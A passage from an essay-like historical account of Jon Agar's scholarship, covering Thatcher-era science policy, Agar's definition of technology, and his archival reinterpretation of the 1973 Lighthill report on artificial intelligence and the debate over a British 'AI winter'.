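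The cuts fell outside the universities' project grants. In July 1989 the education minister Robert Jackson told the Commons, according to Hansard (1989), that his department had withdrawn no near-market funding, because its science budget paid only for basic and strategic research. Jon Turney reported in The Scientist, however, that officials at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food were reviewing a research budget of about $200 million a year to see what they could transfer to industry within two years, and that thousands of researchers at state institutes might lose their jobs as a result. Farming is a difficult case for Guise's principle, because most farms are too small to run a laboratory, and a farmer who paid for a better way of growing wheat could not easily stop the neighbours from copying it.

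Agar mainly criticises the policy for resting on selective, anecdotal history. Guise had claimed, in a passage Joyner quotes from the book, that "the greatest economic rewards have always resulted from advances in fundamental knowledge". A few famous successes cannot establish this. Testing it would also require counting the basic research that led to nothing and the applied research that brought economic rewards. Even the examples are doubtful. Physicists discovered nuclear fission without a product in mind, but turning it into a usable source of energy took an enormous government programme with a definite goal. Applied work can also open up a new basic science, as it did when Lovell began his astronomy at Jodrell Bank with surplus wartime army radar.

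If Agar's working-worlds model is right, this second route is common, and a government that stops paying for practical research may also be cutting off a source of new scientific questions. But even if Guise was wrong about the history of electricity, he could still be right that officials are bad at choosing products. Agar's criticism therefore weakens the case for basic science as an investment more than the case against subsidising companies.

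An earlier explanation put less weight on any single adviser. In *The Poverty of Science* (1989), David Edgerton and Kirsty Hughes argued that the government wanted to control the scientific community, and that some scientists and policy experts had encouraged it to concentrate research and direct it from the centre. They thought this could damage Britain's capacity to innovate. They wrote without access to the files, but Guise's briefing partly supports them, since it describes how ACOST's members and the education department's officials wanted to direct research in this way. It also shows that somebody close to Thatcher was arguing against it. Agar's archival account therefore better explains who won the argument about near-market research, while Edgerton and Hughes better describe the system that most university scientists had to work under.

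Joyner, an emeritus professor of chemistry, called the book exemplary and thought its most important contribution was showing who had influence and who did not. He had a stake in the story, having chaired Save British Science and its successor from 1996 to 2007, but he accepted Agar's finding that the group had little effect on Thatcher's policies. Agar also believes that Thatcher's training as a chemist made her more than a "conviction politician", to which Joyner replied, "Perhaps, but perhaps not much more."

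Joyner says that later governments kept the philosophy behind Thatcher's science policy but funded science far more generously from 1997. Agar wrote in Research Professional News that industrial strategy became off limits in the 1980s and that Britain has recently had to relearn how to do it.

### What counts as a technology

Guise's division of labour between government and industry assumed that everyone could tell science from technology. Agar examined the meaning of "technology" in a 2020 essay review of Eric Schatzberg's *Technology: Critical History of a Concept* (2018). Schatzberg had sorted two thousand years of writers into an instrumental camp, which treats technology as a means to an end, and a cultural camp, which treats it as a creative expression of human values. He sided with the cultural camp, partly because he thought the instrumental view encouraged determinism, the belief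 that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change.

Agar admired the history but rejected the choice. The cultural definition covers all the practices people use to transform the material world, and it is hard to think of a practice that involves no materials at some point. He also pointed out that an instrumentalist need not be a determinist, because people can choose between several means to the same end and be as creative as they like in making them.

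Agar defines a technology as a "designed, material means to an end". The word "material" excludes prayers, speech and swimming strokes, which are means to ends but need no external equipment. "Designed" excludes the bare ground, which stops people from falling as a platform does, but which nobody designed.

Agar adds that all technologies "intervene between scales". A driver's small movement of a steering wheel becomes a large movement of a car. Refrigerators work on a scale of temperature, and lamps on a scale of brightness. In another example, a scientist in Pasadena changes a few lines of code, and 18 hours later electrons shift inside the Voyager 1 spacecraft, far beyond Neptune. The idea suits telescopes and engines well, but "all technologies" may be too strong, because it is harder to say what scales a chair intervenes between.

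The historian Jonnie Penn adopted the definition in the Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023), a historical review for policymakers. Penn asked whether AI is comparable with earlier scientific instruments such as the microscope, and which scales it intervenes between. Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler had described machine learning as a kind of lens that magnifies knowledge and reveals patterns in data too large for people to examine. Penn found this comparison attractive at first but weak on inspection, because knowledge, unlike brightness or temperature, is not a stable quantity. What counts as knowledge changes with how people assess it, and past attempts to reduce it to fixed axioms failed.

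Agar's article suggests that the lack of an agreed scale for knowledge does not rule out the comparison with a lens. He writes that instruments can help create the scales they work on, through measurement and the definition of units. Temperature, for example, was a vague notion before people had reliable thermometers. Anyone who makes the comparison still has to say what the lens magnifies and in what units.

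Penn's other use of the definition is more convincing. Statistics has no physical form, so it is not a technology in Agar's sense, but AI depends on a huge physical system of computers and on the people who run it. AI has relied on large-scale digital machinery since the 1950s, even though its methods have changed repeatedly. Penn therefore compared AI with the earlier history of computing instead of with the microscope, and he cited *The Government Machine* on states' efforts to sort and rank their files.

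## The Lighthill report reinterpreted

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, wrote a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) for the Science Research Council (SRC), which published it in April 1973. In the familiar story, an outsider spent two months on the subject, announced that its central part had failed, and brought on an "AI winter", a sharp fall in research funding and interest.

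The story is mostly about Edinburgh. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, was Reader in Surgical Science at the University of Edinburgh when he started a small research group in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square in 1963. The university's *History of AI at Edinburgh* divides the subject's development into four periods, the first of which ends with the Lighthill report.

In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar used Lighthill's papers at UCL and Michie's at the British Library to investigate why Lighthill wrote what he did. He concluded that Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, had steered the review before it began, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

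### Automation, the brain and the bridge

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the field into categories A, B and C. Category A was advanced automation, machines that replace people for specific purposes such as reading typescript, translating or proving theorems. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists build models of the brain's processes and compare them with experimental data. He thought both had clear aims and some respectable results.

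B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device that mimics human abilities without doing anyone's job, such as a machine that stacks blocks on a table or a program that plays chess. Researchers defended this work by saying it would supply ideas to both automation and brain research. Lighthill thought the case for AI as a single field depended on that defence. If it failed, in his view, automation belonged with control engineering and computer science, and the brain models with neurobiology and psychology.

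Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten possible actions at every step of a task, it has 100 two-step plans to consider, 1,000 three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, so faster hardware helps little. Lighthill argued that programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. His best example was Heuristic DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer data. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, but they evaluated positions with a formula that people had constructed from their own experience of the game.

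Meanwhile, conventional engineering was doing well. An automatic landing system from Smiths, based on classical control technology, had satisfied the Air Registration Board that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

Lighthill added a postscript about Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a simulated table of blocks in English. Some researchers thought it had rescued the idea of a unified AI. Lighthill admired it but doubted that its method would work in a larger world. He was right about this program, as *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM, shows. It reports that Winograd later said the famous dialogue had been carefully scripted and the program was never robust even among its blocks.

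Lighthill's other judgements have a mixed record. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, a retired civil servant's review of the report, Lam (1990) found him right about printed characters and ordinary speech but too gloomy about machine translation. Lam also thought he had underestimated how far human knowledge and programming short cuts could limit the combinatorial explosion. The general-purpose systems of recent years do not contradict Lighthill's forecast, because he refused to speculate beyond 2000, but they do count against his suggestion that clever software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself.

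Agar found it ironic that Lighthill's scheme resembled one of Michie's own. In a 1965 report on computing for the SRC, Michie had pictured the field as a dumb-bell, with computer science and automation at one end, computer-based brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. The resemblance is so close that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

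### The replies

The SRC printed the survey with comments from four researchers, not all of whom opposed it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and said he therefore had less to add than Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, whose commentary was the longest. Sutherland wanted to keep the middle category, B. Michie (1990) recalled in *Lighthill 17 years on* that Sutherland said the B should have stood for "basic" AI, which needed nurturing.

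Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh in 1967 to study memory and language with computers, largely agreed with Lighthill. He thought the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for such work. His one complaint was that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software.

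Michie objected to almost everything, including Lighthill's qualifications, haste and choice of people to consult, and was still making these complaints in the 1980s. By his account, Lighthill asked to see Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, on a visit in 1972, but did not want anyone to switch it on or the project's leaders to explain it. The American AI researcher John McCarthy objected to Lighthill's categories. In a review that Agar quotes, he wrote that if readers took them seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

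Michie gave his fullest answer in a private paper of August 1972, "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'", titled after Keats's sonnet on Chapman's Homer. He defended robots as a way to discover theory. A program given a written list of blocks and their positions has only the facts its programmer thought of, whereas a robot with a camera has to deal with shadows, clutter and parts that slip. Researchers can learn from its failures what their theory of perception has left out. Michie credited the psychologist Richard Gregory with the Edinburgh project's motto, "the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself". Agar traces the idea to a 1968 memo by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who was reporting a view held at the Stanford Research Institute.

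On this defence, it hardly matters whether a robot does useful work, just as it hardly matters whether a particle accelerator does. Lighthill and Michie therefore disagreed about the purpose of research as well as the robots' performance. Michie did make some of the scientific case publicly. His Nature article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) gave the goal of AI as "a systematic theory of intelligent processes, wherever they may be found".

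### Flowers's steer

Lighthill presented his survey as an independent report by someone outside the field, and told readers to treat it as a highly personal view. Agar found that the SRC had already given Lighthill guidance, citing a letter Flowers sent on 20 September 1971, ten months before the date on the survey.

The steer is evidence of what the SRC expected to hear, but weaker evidence that Flowers determined the result. Lighthill could have ignored it, and he consulted widely. In the report he thanks about fifty people, including Michie, McCarthy and most of the other leading researchers in AI. He later claimed for 39 full days' work at £12.60 a day, a total of £491.40.

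Agar guesses from the timing that some of the conversations were franker than others. In February 1972 Lighthill was in touch with Alan Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge and so may have had less reason to be tactful about his old colleagues. The arrangements afterwards are better documented. Flowers was to chair a small group that included Lighthill, Needham and Sutherland.

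Michie also complained about procedure. The SRC's council already had a review of computing from its own specialist committee, published in June 1972, which singled out machine intelligence for more support. Michie said that Flowers, the SRC's chairman, personally commissioned the second opinion after reading a draft of that review, and never put it to the council. Michie was hardly neutral, but Lighthill also wrote that the chairman had decided to commission the report.

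The dates suggest that the private version did much of the damage. According to Michie, the SRC stopped funding the Freddy project in February 1973, two months before the report came out. The published text omits all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research, including those most relevant to Edinburgh's grants, so the public debate was about a general survey.

The SRC had a financial reason for concern. According to the overview attached to a copy of the *Lighthill 1973 Report*, Edinburgh wanted a DEC10, the American computer that most US researchers used. Jon Bushell, the Royal Society's modern records archivist, wrote in December 2025 that both Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for expensive American hardware, and he connects the steer to this cost.

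### Lighthill's idea of good research

Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's own convictions. Lighthill had made his name with work on jet noise, and according to an obituary that Agar cites, he held back his founding paper on the subject for sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers could understand it. In 1962, when he was director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory, he lectured its chemists, metallurgists and physicists on the same theme. He told a mechanics conference that year that an applied mathematician had to cover rigorous reasoning, numerical computation, physical argument and a practical problem, and link them. He then helped found the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications.

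The best test of Agar's interpretation is an episode from 1966, because it involved neither computers nor Michie. Lighthill sat on a panel reviewing Culham, the British laboratory for research on fusion energy. He and Frank Jones, of the electronics company Mullard, dissented and wrote a minority report against the fusion research. Jones was just as keen on applied science, so he may have influenced the wording. Even so, Lighthill was applying the same standard to another expensive field with a distant goal, five years before Flowers wrote to him about AI.

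Agar also cites Lighthill's November 1982 reply to John Kingman, who chaired the SRC's successor. Kingman had sent him a new review by Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who wanted AI research strengthened, especially at Edinburgh. Lighthill praised the £350 million Alvey programme, the British government's new scheme for computing research with industry. He complained about people who wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences, which were prospering, "at the expense of British industry, which is not!" Someone who simply disliked AI would not have welcomed Alvey. But by 1982 Lighthill had a controversial report to defend, so the letter is a less reliable guide to his views in 1972 than the papers from the 1960s.

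The report's pages on automation fit Agar's reading well. Lighthill expected progress to be fastest where researchers worked on practical problems and learned the technology and economics around them. For this reason, he admired a new Japanese programme for automating factory assembly.

The fit is poorer for brain research. Lighthill approved of it while describing it as the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake". If he had judged everything by its practical use, he should have been as hard on models of the visual cortex as on robots. In both automation and brain research, he seems to have wanted demanding specialists from outside computing, engineers for the first and experimental biologists for the second, who could tell researchers when they were wrong. He used the phrase "field of application" for both. The need for outside criticism is a broader principle than closeness to practical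 problems, and it explains more of the report. It also makes the case a slightly awkward illustration of Agar's working-worlds model, in which the problems are practical.

Agar's two findings also compete to some extent as explanations of the report's conclusions. If Lighthill had been saying much the same thing since 1962, Flowers did not need to tell him what to conclude, and choosing him may have been enough.

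### Edinburgh's quarrels

The sociologist James Fleck offered a more local explanation in 1982. Agar quotes him as writing that AI at Edinburgh attracted hostility because of its concentration of talent, its publicity and, perhaps above all, its freedom from the heavy teaching loads of other departments. This explains why Michie had so few allies in his own university when the report came, but not why Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, divided the subject as he did. Agar's evidence is better on that question.

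Fleck also recorded that Michie liked big team projects with possible industrial uses, and helped to start a university company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language developed in his department. If Lighthill wanted research with practical links, Michie was already doing some, which is a problem for Agar's interpretation. Agar raises the difficulty himself in a footnote, asking whether Lighthill did not know about the company, ignored it or set it aside, but he leaves the question open.

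One possible answer is that Lighthill had come to distrust Michie personally. In the 1982 letter he said that Gregory and Longuet-Higgins had left Edinburgh because of difficulties with Michie. He told Kingman that the atmosphere after his report had allowed the university to reorganise, and that AI had gone on very satisfactorily "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

Bushell gives a less one-sided account of the same quarrels. Gregory left in 1970 after the Medical Research Council agreed to fund a laboratory for him in Bristol. He had handled the department's routine administration, and after he left his colleagues quarrelled over who should take it on and who could use the computers. Longuet-Higgins stayed until 1974, and Bushell thinks that his refusal to defend the department against Lighthill probably hastened his move to Sussex. If so, the report contributed to one of the departures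 that Lighthill blamed on Michie.

Lighthill gave another reason in a 1986 interview, which both Agar and Michie cite. He said he had been "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each could get on with what they really needed to do. Michie took this as proof that Lighthill's central belief was a hostility to interdisciplinary work. He called the belief nonsense, since AI is exactly where the study of computing and the study of thought overlap. The interview does show that Lighthill meant to break the bridge between the two fields, whatever he thought about applications. But his own work ranged from jet engines to the swimming of fish, so a general dislike of crossing disciplines seems unlikely.

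### A British winter

Agar starts from the usual view that the report set off a first AI winter, although his abstract attributes this view to other people. Three years later Haigh (2023), a historian of computing, denied in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that there had been one, arguing that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s, with more organisations, bigger conferences and fuller classes. In lecture slides from the same year, Haigh named the Lighthill report and contrasted it with the growth of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, whose membership rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

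That is a large increase, but all of computing was growing. According to Haigh's follow-up column in Communications of the ACM, the number of American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 2,388 at the start of the 1970s to 15,121 ten years later. At a steady rate, that is growth of about 2.5 times every five years, close to SIGART's growth of about 2.8 times. AI may therefore have grown little faster than computer science as a whole. Membership figures also don't measure funding. The podcast network TWiT, summarising an interview with Haigh, reports that he accepts there was a funding "frost" at the leading American laboratories.

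None of these numbers covers Britain, the only country where Lighthill's opinion could decide a grant. Accounts of what happened there mostly agree. Michie, who used the term "AI winter" for the British case, described a collapse of funding that drove trained researchers overseas. Bushell says that money for basic AI research dried up quickly. The overview in the *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, and Lam saw a shadow over the field until the early 1980s. Michie had lost his own project, so his account deserves somewhat less weight, and yearly totals of SRC grants for AI would be better evidence than anyone's memories. But AI could have slumped in Britain while growing internationally. Agar's account withstands Haigh's criticism if "winter" refers to Britain, but probably not if it refers to the whole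 field.

The phrase "AI Winter" was not in use at the time either. Haigh's column quotes Drew McDermott of Yale, who said on a panel at an American conference in 1984 that some people were already using the term for a feared future collapse, by analogy with nuclear winter. When applied to the 1970s, the term is an analyst's category in Agar's sense.

Lam plausibly explains how one short report could have so much effect. He had sat on a government research board and found that its members, like the jurors he served with at about the same time, often had no opinion until somebody expressed a strong one. The report gave such committees a strong opinion. Lam thought its reputation had far more influence than its text, particularly on the great majority who had never read it.

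The Alvey programme ended the British shortage, after Japan's plans for a "fifth generation" of computers had alarmed governments in Europe and America. According to Michie, its officials were still so wary of Lighthill's verdict that they avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and coined "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. Research on planning and logic programming did well under the new name, but machine learning was harder to fit in. The programme's official reviewer estimated that it had added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI research, but Lam thought this still measured resources rather than results. Haigh places Alvey in a government-funded bubble whose collapse in the late 1980s began what he considers the real AI winter. Alvey's close links with industry, which had made it attractive to Lighthill, did not protect it from the collapse.

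### Agar on AI in public

Agar discussed AI publicly long before he wrote the article. Braggoscope, an index of the BBC radio discussion programme *In Our Time*, lists him as a guest on the 8 December 2005 edition about artificial intelligence, two years after *The Government Machine* was published.

In March 2021 Agar gave a lunchtime lecture at UCL, where Lighthill had been provost from 1979 to 1989. The title, "Why Did a Former UCL Provost think Research in AI Should be Stopped?", goes further than the published report, since Lighthill wanted more work on automation and the brain. In the description WeAreSTS published with the recording, Agar connected Lighthill's approach with the recent return of "grand challenges", in which governments organise research around large practical problems, and with a similar industrial strategy for science. He added that, with AI important again, "we can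 learn from the past fortunes of the subject".

The comparison with grand challenges fits Lighthill's views on automation. It fits his views on robots less well, because a grand challenge usually involves people from different disciplines working together on a distant goal, and Michie could have described Freddy in those terms.

Bushell called Agar's article excellent and relied on it for the point that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer". He did not say how much the steer affected the conclusions, and he did not use the argument about practical problems, for which Agar has much more evidence.
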